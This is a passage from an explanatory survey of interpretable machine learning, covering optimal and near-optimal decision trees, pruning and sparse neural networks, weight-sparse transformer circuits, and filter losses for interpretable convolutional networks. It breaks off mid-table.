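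The same reasoning lets the algorithm discard unfinished trees. Suppose the best complete tree so far scores 0.09, and an unfinished tree has one fixed leaf that makes eight errors. Even if one more leaf classified all the remaining patients correctly, the score would be $0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10$, so the algorithm can discard this tree and every tree that extends it. With six errors in the fixed leaf, the best possible score would be 0.08 and the algorithm would keep the tree. But some of the remaining patients may have identical records and different diagnoses, and no tree can separate them. If these patients guarantee two more errors, the lower bound on the score rises to 0.10 and the algorithm discards the tree.

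When the bounds for the full data set meet, the algorithm has proved that no allowed tree has a better training score. A greedy algorithm does not show how far its tree is from the best one.

### GOSDT and MurTree

*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) introduced GOSDT, which minimises a loss plus a penalty for each leaf. The loss can be the error rate or can be based on a measure suited to rare classes, such as balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes). GOSDT needs no depth limit because the penalty keeps the tree small.

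*MurTree* (Demirović, Lukina and colleagues, 2020) finds the tree with the fewest training errors under hard limits on the depth and the number of questions. This suits a user who knows how large a tree people can read. With a penalty for each leaf, some tree sizes can never be selected, as happened to the two-leaf tree in the earlier pruning example, whereas a user of MurTree can ask for the best tree with at most one question.

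Much of MurTree's speed comes from a special procedure for trees with two levels of questions. It counts how often features occur together in each class, then calculates the errors of these small trees from the counts without going back to the data. MurTree also reuses results from similar groups of cases. If every allowed tree makes at least 12 errors on one group, and a second group contains all but three of those cases, every allowed tree makes at least nine errors on the second. On a German credit data set with 1,000 cases and 112 yes-or-no features, MurTree found the best tree of depth four in two seconds, while an earlier exact method, DL8.5, took 326 seconds. At depth five, MurTree took 86 seconds and DL8.5 did not finish in ten minutes.

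### The gap between greedy and optimal trees

Babbar and colleagues put the gap between greedy and optimal trees at one to two percentage points on average, and up to ten on some data sets. They cite Demirović and colleagues for both figures, and van der Linden and colleagues for the average as well.

Van der Linden and colleagues compared CART with optimal trees on 109 data sets with two classes, choosing the size of each tree by cross-validation on the training data. When both methods had the same depth limit, the optimal trees were on average 1.3 percentage points more accurate on new cases at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. CART without a depth limit was slightly more accurate than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large. Optimal trees are therefore much more useful to people who need to read the tree than to people who care only about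 accuracy.

The evidence from Demirović and colleagues is weaker. They compared MurTree with CART on 84 data sets, but for each method they reported the accuracy of whichever settings did best on the test cases. This favours the method with more settings to try, and MurTree had 20 combinations of depth and size while CART had four depths. When they made MurTree use the same depth and number of questions as CART's tree, the two were about equally accurate on new cases, even though MurTree's trees fitted the training data better.

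Van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees were less sensitive to noise than greedy ones when they tuned the trees' size. When they fixed the depth and did not tune the size, the optimal trees overfitted small samples. This fits a long-standing objection to optimal trees, that a search through so many candidates is bound to find some that fit the training data by chance.

More data did not close the gap between CART and optimal trees either. In experiments on artificial data from trees with at most eight leaves, CART reached 100% accuracy with enough data, but it needed 11 leaves where the optimal trees needed eight. With a depth limit, CART's accuracy levelled off at 98%. The true trees had three levels of questions, but van der Linden and colleagues note that CART could not recover them even with a limit of four. On real data about electricity prices, with 10,000 training cases,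 an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with over a hundred. Unlike Oates and Jensen, van der Linden and colleagues found that greedy trees on large data sets became much more accurate as they grew, so not all of this growth came from fitting noise.

### Yes-or-no features, depth and running time

Most exact methods accept only yes-or-no features, so users must first turn a number such as age into questions such as "older than 60?". A feature with 60 different values allows 59 such questions, and ten features like that allow 590. Users therefore often keep only some thresholds, and the search then finds the best tree for those thresholds, which may not be the best for the original data. Lin and colleagues show that even a seemingly harmless shortcut, ruling out any threshold between two neighbouring cases of the same class, can reduce accuracy. On a two-feature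 data set they built for the purpose, it lowered the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

Van der Linden and colleagues kept ten thresholds per numerical feature in their main experiments. They also tried a method that uses all thresholds, which finished within 24 hours on 92 of the data sets. The average gains over CART were similar, at 1.2 points for depth three and 1.4 for depth four, but were no longer statistically significant.

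The number of features and the depth of the tree affect the running time far more than the number of cases does. MurTree took one second to find the best tree of depth five for a credit data set with 10,459 cases and 17 yes-or-no features. For an appendicitis data set with 106 cases and 530 features, it took 422 seconds. Van der Linden and colleagues consider depth four practical for up to about 250 yes-or-no features with 100,000 cases, or 150 features with a million. They describe trees beyond depth five as hard to optimise.

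A depth limit also restricts the tree's shape. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study preferred deep trees with few leaves, but a search limited to depth four or five can't find a chain with eight leaves, which needs seven levels of questions.

Rudin and colleagues set a goal for the field of optimising trees as fast as CART grows them. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) speeds up GOSDT by first training an ensemble of small trees and using it to guess which thresholds to keep and what bounds to use. On one data set about criminal reoffending (COMPAS) and one about credit (FICO), this version generally reached a given accuracy faster than a commercial program for optimal trees. However, its guesses can exclude the best tree for the original data. More recent work includes *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees* (2026), which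 proposes a general framework for such searches, and *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026). "Anytime" methods can return a usable tree whenever the user stops them.

### SPLIT: exact near the root, greedy near the leaves

Babbar and colleagues observe that greedy choices do most of their damage near the root. Near the leaves, where few questions remain, greedy subtrees are almost as good as optimal ones. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore searches exactly only down to a chosen "lookahead" depth:

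1. It considers every combination of questions down to the lookahead depth.
2. It completes each combination with greedy subtrees and scores the whole tree, using bounds to skip combinations that cannot win.
3. It keeps the upper questions of the best tree. As an option, it then replaces each greedy subtree with the best possible one, which it finds with GOSDT.

A lookahead depth of one is enough for the exclusive-or example. If the tree starts with A, the greedy algorithm picks B on both sides and the total score is 0.04. If it starts with C, no further question reduces the errors and the score is 0.42, so SPLIT starts with A. If illness instead depended on whether an odd number of three features were "yes", SPLIT would need a lookahead depth of two, because any first question would leave an exclusive-or of the other two features. Babbar and colleagues prove that for any depth limit there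 are data on which a greedy tree is barely better than guessing and SPLIT is almost always right. SPLIT can still miss the best tree, because it chooses the upper questions by how well greedy subtrees perform below them.

At depth five with a lookahead of two, the running time grows with the cube of the number of features, whereas a full search's time grows with the fifth power. Doubling the number of features multiplies the time by about eight instead of 32. A variant, LicketySPLIT, looks ahead only one level, fixes the first question and then repeats the procedure on each branch. Its running time grows with the square of the number of features.

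Babbar and colleagues tested these settings on nine data sets, including COMPAS, home-equity loans and bicycle rentals in Washington, and averaged the results over three random divisions into training and test cases. On the bicycle data, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about ten and LicketySPLIT about one. Overall, they report that their methods are often more than 100 times faster than others, with a "negligible" loss in accuracy or sparsity. The advantage disappears when the penalty per leaf is so high that the best tree is tiny, because every method then finishes in about a second. GOSDT returned its best tree so far if it reached a limit of 1,200 seconds, so SPLIT's results were not always compared with a proven optimum. They also ran SPLIT at depth six, but left out GOSDT and MurTree because those would have taken much longer.

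### Choosing among near-equal trees

Many different trees may score almost as well as the best one. Xin and colleagues define the Rashomon set as all trees $T$ for which

$$\text{Obj}(T) \le (1 + \varepsilon)\,\text{Obj}(T^*),$$

where $\text{Obj}$ is the error rate plus the price of the leaves, $T^*$ is usually the best tree, and $\varepsilon$ is a margin that the user sets. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01 and the best tree has five leaves and a 15% error rate, for a score of 0.20. With a margin of 5%, the set includes every tree that scores up to 0.21. A tree with three leaves and an 18% error rate just qualifies, and a user might prefer it because it is shorter.

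With the whole set, users can apply criteria that are hard to write into an objective. A hospital could look for a tree that avoids an expensive test, or one whose questions make sense to its doctors. The set also shows how much a feature matters in general. One tree may rely heavily on blood pressure while an equally good one ignores it. If every tree in the set relies on blood pressure, that is much stronger evidence that accurate trees of this size need it. But these trees are near-equal on the training data, so users still have to check the one they choose on new cases.

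TreeFARMS, a program by Xin and colleagues, was the first to list the complete set for sparse trees. It runs GOSDT to find the best score, calculates the threshold, and searches again, discarding a subproblem only if its lower bound is above the threshold. For each group of cases, it combines every acceptable subtree on the left of a question with every acceptable subtree on the right, as long as their total score is within the limit. Many subtrees have the same score, so TreeFARMS stores them together. If 1,000 left subtrees share one score and 1,000 right subtrees share another, a single entry covers a million trees.

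The set can still be too large for memory. On COMPAS, with a penalty of 0.005 per leaf and a margin of 15%, it contains about $10^{12}$ trees. That is too many to read, so a user has to filter the set or draw a random sample. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) introduces SORTD, a program that produces the trees from best to worst and can stop after any number, so the user doesn't have to guess a margin in advance. SORTD lists the same full set up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS, but it still can't handle greater depths and larger data sets.

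Babbar and colleagues instead approximate the set with RESPLIT, which uses SPLIT for the upper questions and TreeFARMS for the subtrees below them. They used it to measure each feature's importance across ten resampled versions of a data set. On the bicycle data this took 194 seconds instead of 14,330, and the importance scores were almost identical. The individual trees were less reliable on some data. On an HIV data set, only 243 of the 460 trees RESPLIT returned belonged to the true Rashomon set, though nearly all the others came within 0.01 of qualifying. These counts don't show how many trees in the true set RESPLIT missed, which matters to a user looking for one tree with a particular property.

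## Does pruning a neural network make it readable?

Pruning a neural network means setting some of its weights to zero or removing whole units. Engineers usually do this to make the network smaller and faster. A pruned decision tree has fewer questions, and each remaining question is as clear as before. But the units of a network often have no clear meaning, and cutting the connections between them does not give them one.

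### Removing weights and removing units

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least, and then trains the remaining weights further to recover lost accuracy. Suppose a unit computes

$$0.9x_1 - 0.02x_2 + 0.6x_3 + 0.05x_4.$$

Removing half of a unit's weights might leave, for example, $0.9x_1 + 0.6x_3$, which is easier to calculate. But if $x_1$ comes from a unit that detects dog faces and $x_3$ from one that detects car wheels, the pruned unit still responds to both dog faces and car wheels. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

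Networks often have many more weights than they need. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (von Rad and Seuffert, 2024) cites an experiment in which Han and colleagues cut the number of weights in the image classifier AlexNet to a ninth, while its accuracy fell only from 57.2% to 57.1%. This saves memory but not always time, because the removed weights become scattered zeros that standard hardware can't easily skip. Removing whole filters leaves smaller matrices without gaps, so the network runs faster. It also leaves fewer units to study, though they aren't necessarily easier to interpret.

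### Tests on pruned image networks

Pruning could make a network easier to interpret by removing superfluous weights that obscure a simpler function, or it might make interpretation harder by forcing the smaller network to fit several concepts into each unit. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested this on three copies of ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet data set. In each round they removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and trained again.

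They measured interpretability with network dissection, which compares the image regions where a unit responds most strongly with regions people have labelled "dog", "grass" and so on. A unit counts as interpretable if, for some concept, the overlap is more than 5% of the total area the two regions cover. This is a lenient test, since two regions of 100 pixels each would pass with only ten pixels in common ($10/190 \approx 5.3\%$).

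The pruned network matched the original's accuracy until only 16.8% of the weights remained. Up to that point, Frankle and Bau also found little change in how many of the 2,048 units they examined were interpretable, or in how many different concepts those units detected. Both numbers then declined along with accuracy, and concepts such as objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than simpler ones. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept. Pruning therefore did not make the units more interpretable, though it did no harm until too many weights were removed.

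Frankle and Bau removed only individual weights and noted that removing filters might have a different effect. Von Rad and Seuffert removed weights, filters or a layer's input channels from another image network, GoogLeNet. They used an automatic score to estimate how easily a person could predict which new images will activate a unit, after seeing images that activate it strongly and weakly. The correlation between this score and the share of weights removed was 0.092, which they call no significant relationship. However, some networks with an accuracy of 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, also scored highly. A network that sorts images by colour, for example, could have very predictable units and useless answers, so the score can't show whether pruning made the network's decisions easier to understand.

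Extra training can hide the accuracy lost to pruning. When they removed 80% of GoogLeNet's weights by cutting input channels and retrained it for 50 passes through the data, it reached 70.5% accuracy, slightly above the original network. But the unpruned network reached 72.1% with 50 extra passes, so pruning lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. With 60% of the weights removed, the pruned network reached 72.3%, so pruning did not reduce accuracy.

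Pruning may even make post-hoc explanations less useful. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) cites work by Ghosh and Batmanghelich on heatmaps that mark the pixels most relevant to a prediction. As they pruned a network further, the marked pixels shifted from the objects to the background.

### Making only the final layer sparse

The last layer of an image classifier is usually a linear model. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of features, and the last layer combines them into a score for each class. ResNet-50 has 2,048 of these features and 1,000 classes, so its last layer alone has about two million weights.

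Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the earlier layers as they were and trained a new, sparse final layer. They used the elastic net, which adds the following penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_i \beta_i^2 + \alpha \sum_i |\beta_i|\right).$$

Here $\beta_i$ are the weights and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The second sum is the lasso penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The first sum keeps the other weights small, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. A large $\lambda$ leaves few features, and more enter as it falls. Wong and colleagues fitted layers across this range of $\lambda$ and chose the sparsest one whose accuracy was within 5% of the best on validation data, so they accepted some of the accuracy losses below in return for sparsity. On ImageNet, 20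 to 30 features per class were enough.

| Task | Ordinary final layer | Sparse final layer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 74.0% | 72.2% |
| Places-10 scenes | 83.3% | 77.4% |
| Sentiment of sentences | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 82.5% |
| Obscene comments | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| Insulting comments | 72.7% | 77.1% |

Keeping the ordinary layer and looking only at its largest weights can be misleading. When Wong and colleagues restricted the ordinary ImageNet layer to its ten largest weights per class, accuracy fell to 58.5%, compared with 69.8% for the sparse layer under the same restriction.

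They also tested whether people could predict the model's output. Participants saw pictures illustrating five features that the model used for an unnamed class, together with their weights, and picked which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. Over 1,000 tasks they were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the ordinary one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Both layers drew on the same features, but the sparse one used 20 for a decision and the ordinary one used 2,048, so five features made up a much larger part of the sparse layer's decision. A sparse final layer shows which features count, but people still need a post-hoc method to find out what each feature detects.

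A sparse layer can still reveal faults. Wong and colleagues examined a toxicity classifier that its developers had retrained to stop it treating words about religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of toxicity. The sparse layer showed that the model now treated such words as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to the end of one toxic comment lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.49, enough to change the label to non-toxic.

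### Training a language model with few connections

All of these methods start from a network trained with every connection available. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead imposed sparsity during training, so the network had to learn a solution that needs few connections.

Their models are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from some positions in this list, called channels, and writes to others. Layers of neurons called MLPs process each token separately, while attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

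After every training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They let all weights be nonzero at first, then lowered the share over the first half of training, down to about one in 1,000 for the sparsest models. Ordinary pruning removes weights from a network that is already trained, but here a weight set to zero can become nonzero again if it turns out to be useful. They also forced about three quarters of the activations (the outputs of neurons and other units) to zero at each step of the computation.

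This might give units a meaning because spreading a concept over many channels requires many connections. If 50 neurons depend on whether a piece of text is inside quotation marks, reading that fact takes 1,000 weights when it is spread over 20 channels, but only 50 when it is held in one.

To check whether this had happened, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple Python tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do it. A circuit consists of nodes (such as neurons and channel reads or writes) and edges, the non-zero weights between them. Their pruning algorithm gives every node an on-off switch and trains the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. A node that is off always outputs its average value over the training text. The target loss was 0.15, or a probability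 of about 86% for the correct token.

### How the model closes a string

One task is to close a piece of text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges and works in two steps.

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer process the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a quotation has started. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
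2. At the end of the text, an attention head looks back for a token where the first neuron was active and copies the second neuron's value from it. A positive value makes the model output a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

An attention head decides where to look by multiplying a number at the current token, the query, by a number at each earlier token, the key. It then turns the products into shares that add up to one. In this circuit the query is practically constant and the first neuron provides the key. Suppose the query is 1 and the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening mark gets a share of $e^5/(e^5 + 9) \approx 0.94$. If the second neuron's value there is $+1$ for a double mark and $-1$ for a single one, and 0 at the other tokens, the head outputs about $+0.94$ or $-0.94$. (These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the one Gao and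 colleagues describe.)

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens but only 0.01 among 200, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models (those with ordinary, mostly non-zero weights) of similar ability. Because the circuit was used to predict errors on new inputs correctly, there is better evidence that it was understood than a plausible diagram would provide.

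Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The four main components of the quotation circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they think someone could have found this circuit by reading the weights, without test inputs for the task. They doubt this for the bracket circuit, whose six main channels have 283 connections and whose other components, left out of the description, have 1,217 more. They could only partly explain the computation in the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or text.

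### Smaller circuits and their price

On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on its training text. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero shrank the circuits but made predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant shrank the circuits and improved predictions.

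The main drawback is the computing power required. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. One reason is that AI chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion on other calculations. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

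### Do the circuits describe the model?

A pruning algorithm that searches for any small set of nodes with a low loss may find a set that the full model does not use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. But the circuits failed several checks.

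Drori gave the algorithm a nonsensical task: ending a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although there was no reason for the model to have learned this task. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes. Some nodes also behaved differently in the circuit than in the complete model. For example, one was negative for female names in the circuit but positive for male names in the model.

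The most telling check used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pruning data always paired a man with a woman, so a model could choose the correct pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the complete model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must have been matching the first name. Drori ran the pruning algorithm 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 produced circuits that used the second name and failed when both names had the same gender.

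Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the circuits found that way for the pronoun task had around 100 nodes. Drori blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training itself is worthwhile. Gao and colleagues checked that disabling their circuits ruined performance on the tasks, but acknowledged that the circuits did not meet the strictest standards of faithfulness.

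The models have few weights, but the circuit comes from a separate optimisation, which affects whether the models count as intrinsically interpretable. The circuit is partly a post-hoc explanation, so it can misdescribe the model, just as a student model can misdescribe the teacher it was trained to copy.

### What single weights do

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this problem by testing one weight at a time in the complete model. They set each weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and, in a separate test, only where it did not.

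Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0002, so the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves an increase of 0.0009, so 10% of the effect comes from that text. This rule passes because the first percentage must be at least 75% and the second at most 25%. A rule also fails if it applies to more than half of the text, because otherwise a rule that always applies would pass. The table shows the share of non-zero weights whose rules held up reliably on ten new samples of text.

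| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the cleanest because they have the same architecture and training text. It is good evidence that sparsity during training gives individual weights more meaning. But even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights had no reliable rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, so someone could know them all and still not know how the weights work together.

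Sparse activations can also give neurons a clearer meaning. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories in which only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer could be active at a time. A language model described what activated each of 100 neurons and used the description to guess which new passages would activate it. Its guesses were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense model of the same width, where chance is 50%. Offsetting this sparsity required a moderate increase in width. With eight active neurons instead of 64, the model needed about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to reach the same loss.

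### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Since sparse models take so much compute, their main use may be to explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. They also trained the sparse model so that a computation could start in one model, finish in the other, and still produce nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

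They then changed the channel for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated this change into the dense model, which had been about to close a double quotation. The dense model's probability of outputting a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model represents the same facts in a form the bridge can translate, but not that it processes them through the same few connections.

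*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about that second claim. Sheng and Fu trained dense and sparse versions of a transformer with 416 million weights to choose the next step in short logical proofs. When they compared groups of connections, the circuits in the dense version and in one with 75% of its weights set to zero had little in common, sometimes hardly more than random selections. The sets of attention heads overlapped much more, but much of this overlap came from breaking ties between equally important heads the same way every time. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

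Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to copy one of their sparse layers. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons, so a dense layer can compute something similar with units that are much harder to interpret. But ordinary models may be less tangled than this suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into simpler parts.

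Another option, which takes less compute, is to make an existing model sparser. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to reduce the number of attention connections in a trained transformer without raising its loss, so fewer components take part in a given behaviour. The paper also warns against treating the resulting circuits as complete explanations.

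The models in all of this work are far more limited than the language models that people use. Gao and colleagues' models learned only Python, with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, and read at most 256 tokens at a time in most experiments. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes it as difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while large language models have billions. Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. For the most advanced models, they suggest training a bridged sparse model on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests.

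## How does an interpretable convolutional network tie a filter to one object part?

Sparsity limits how many units and connections contribute to an answer, but it doesn't determine what each unit detects. Du and colleagues note that units in higher layers respond to a wider mix of things than those in lower layers. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore add an extra loss to each filter in the highest convolutional layers. An ordinary filter there might respond to both the head and the legs of a cat. The added loss is lower when a filter responds to one part of one kind of object, at one place in the image, and is inactive otherwise.

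Training needs only the usual image labels, such as "cat". Nobody marks parts such as heads and legs or assigns them to filters. Each filter comes to detect one part during training, and that part may not have a name. *Interpretable CNNs* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2019), an extended version of the work, gives the examples of half a head and the region that joins the torso to the tail.

### Templates for a single spot

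A filter's feature map is an $n \times n$ grid of responses, with negative responses set to zero. The part can appear anywhere in the image, so the method uses $n^2$ positive templates, one for each position $\mu$ on the grid. Each template describes the ideal feature map when the part is at that position. Its value at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{\lVert [i,j] - \mu \rVert_1}{n},\; -1\right).$$

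The distance $\lVert [i,j] - \mu \rVert_1$ is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between the two positions. The constant $\tau$ sets the scale, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the values fall away from the peak. With $\beta = 4$ and a three-by-three grid, a position one step from the peak gets $1 - 4/3 = -1/3$, and all positions further away get $-1$. The templates for the centre and the top left corner are

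$$T_{\text{centre}} = \tau\begin{pmatrix}-1 & -\tfrac13 & -1\\ -\tfrac13 & 1 & -\tfrac13\\ -1 & -\tfrac13 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_{\text{corner}} = \tau\begin{pmatrix}1 & -\tfrac13 & -1\\ -\tfrac13 & -1 & -1\\ -1 & -1 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

There is also one negative template, with $-\tau$ at every position, for images that do not contain the part.

The method scores a feature map against a template by multiplying the two grids position by position and adding up the results. A map with a single response of 3 at the centre scores $3\tau$ against the centre template. A map with responses of 3 at two opposite corners scores $3\tau - 3\tau = 0$ against the template for either corner, because each corner's template is negative at the opposite corner. It scores $-6\tau$ against the centre template. A filter that responds in two distant places therefore fits no template well.

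This scoring reflects an assumption that a pattern repeated across an object is more likely to be a texture than a part. Even the left and right eyes should have separate filters, because their surroundings are mirror images.

### The mask

When the network classifies an image, it finds the strongest response in each feature map and selects the template for that position. It multiplies the map by this template, sets any negative results to zero, and passes only this masked map to the next layer. In the three-by-three example, every template value except the peak is negative, so only the strongest response remains. If two opposite corners have responses of 3 and 2.9, the next layer receives nothing from the second corner. On a 14-by-14 map, the template is positive up to three steps from the peak, so at most 25 of the 196 positions can stay nonzero.

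The network masks every image in this way, even if the part is absent, and uses the negative template only in training. The mask limits each filter to one region per image but doesn't guarantee that the region shows the same part every time. A filter that detects both heads and legs could pass on a head from one image and a leg from the next. The loss is meant to prevent this by discouraging the filter from responding strongly to both in the same image.

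### The filter loss

The method converts the score of a feature map $x$ against a template $T$ into a probability:

$$p(x|T) = \frac{1}{Z_T}\exp\Big(\sum_{i,j} x_{ij}\,t_{ij}\Big).$$

$Z_T$ is the sum of the same exponential over the feature maps of all training images, so $p(x|T)$ measures how well this map fits the template compared with other maps. An empty map scores 0 against every template. This is the highest possible score against the negative template, because any response lowers it, but a map with a peak in the right place scores above 0 against a positive template.

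The loss for a filter is minus the mutual information between its feature maps $\mathbf{X}$ and the set of templates $\mathbf{T}$:

$$\text{Loss}_f = -\sum_{x,\,T} p(T)\,p(x|T)\,\big(\log p(x|T) - \log p(x)\big).$$

$p(x)$ is the average of $p(x|T)$ over all templates, weighted by $p(T)$. Zhang and colleagues choose constants that make every template equally likely in advance, so with nine positions and one negative template, each has a probability of 0.1. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is high here if each feature map clearly fits one template and fits the rest poorly.

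The loss can also be written as

$$\text{Loss}_f = -H(\mathbf{T}) + H(\mathbf{T}'|\mathbf{X}) + \sum_x p(\mathbf{T}^+, x)\, H(\mathbf{T}^+|X = x),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant, because it depends only on the probabilities chosen in advance.

The second term is the uncertainty about whether the image contains the part at all, that is, whether a map fits the negative template or any of the positive ones, $\mathbf{T}^+$. This entropy is one bit if the two possibilities are equally likely, and about 0.14 bits if one has a probability of 98%. Reducing it encourages a filter to respond strongly to one category and stay inactive on the others.

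The third term is the uncertainty about where the part is, if it is present. Suppose $\tau = 1$ and, for simplicity, $Z_T$ is the same for all templates. For the map with one response of 3 at the centre, the centre template gets 92% of the probability among the positive templates, and the entropy is about 0.6 bits. For the map with two responses at opposite corners, each corner's template gets 48%, and the entropy is about 1.3 bits. The loss is therefore lower for the map with a single response.

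Training also assigns each filter to the category whose images produce the largest total response on average. If a filter's responses add up to an average of 50 on cat images, 20 on dog images and 10 on bird images, it becomes a cat filter. The method then compares each of its maps for cat images with the positive template for the position of the map's strongest response, and its maps for all other images with the negative template.

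If $\hat{T}$ is the selected template and $\hat{t}_{ij}$ are its values, the gradient of the loss is approximately

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Loss}_f}{\partial x_{ij}} \approx -\,p(\hat{T})\;p(x|\hat{T})\;\hat{t}_{ij}\,\log\frac{p(x|\hat{T})}{p(x)}.$$

The main text of both papers omits the first minus sign, but the appendices include it. If the map fits its template better than average, training raises responses where the template is positive and lowers them where it is negative. For a cat image with responses of 3 and 2.9 at opposite corners, the filter loss raises the first and lowers the second. For a dog image, it lowers both. The network adds these gradients, with a small weight, to those of the ordinary classification loss and passes the sum down to the lower layers.

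### What the experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues modified four image networks: AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16. In each, they applied the method to the top convolutional layer and added another interpretable layer above it. They trained the added layer and the layers after it from scratch, but started the other convolutional layers with weights from networks trained on ImageNet. They used three data sets with labelled animal parts: one with 30 kinds of animal from ImageNet, one with 200 species of bird, which they treated as a single category, and Pascal VOC Part, with six kinds of animal. They used the part labels only to evaluate the filters.

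The first measure, part interpretability, is a stricter version of the network dissection that Frankle and Bau used on pruned networks. It takes the region covered by the strongest 0.5% of a filter's responses and counts a match with a labelled part if the two overlap by more than 20% of their combined area, instead of 5%. Two regions of 100 pixels each would therefore need to share 34 pixels instead of 10. The filter's score is the fraction of images in which it matches its best part.

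The second measure, location instability, is how much the distance between a filter's strongest response and landmarks such as the head varies across images. A filter that always detects the shoulder should give similar distances in every image. The measure is calculated as the standard deviation of these distances, divided by the image's diagonal, so lower is better. It works even if the part has no name, but it would be unsuitable for a snake, whose head and tail move relative to each other.

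The table shows the results on Pascal VOC Part for networks that each recognise one kind of animal. The first number in each cell is for the ordinary network and the second for the interpretable one.

| Network | Part interpretability | Location instability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
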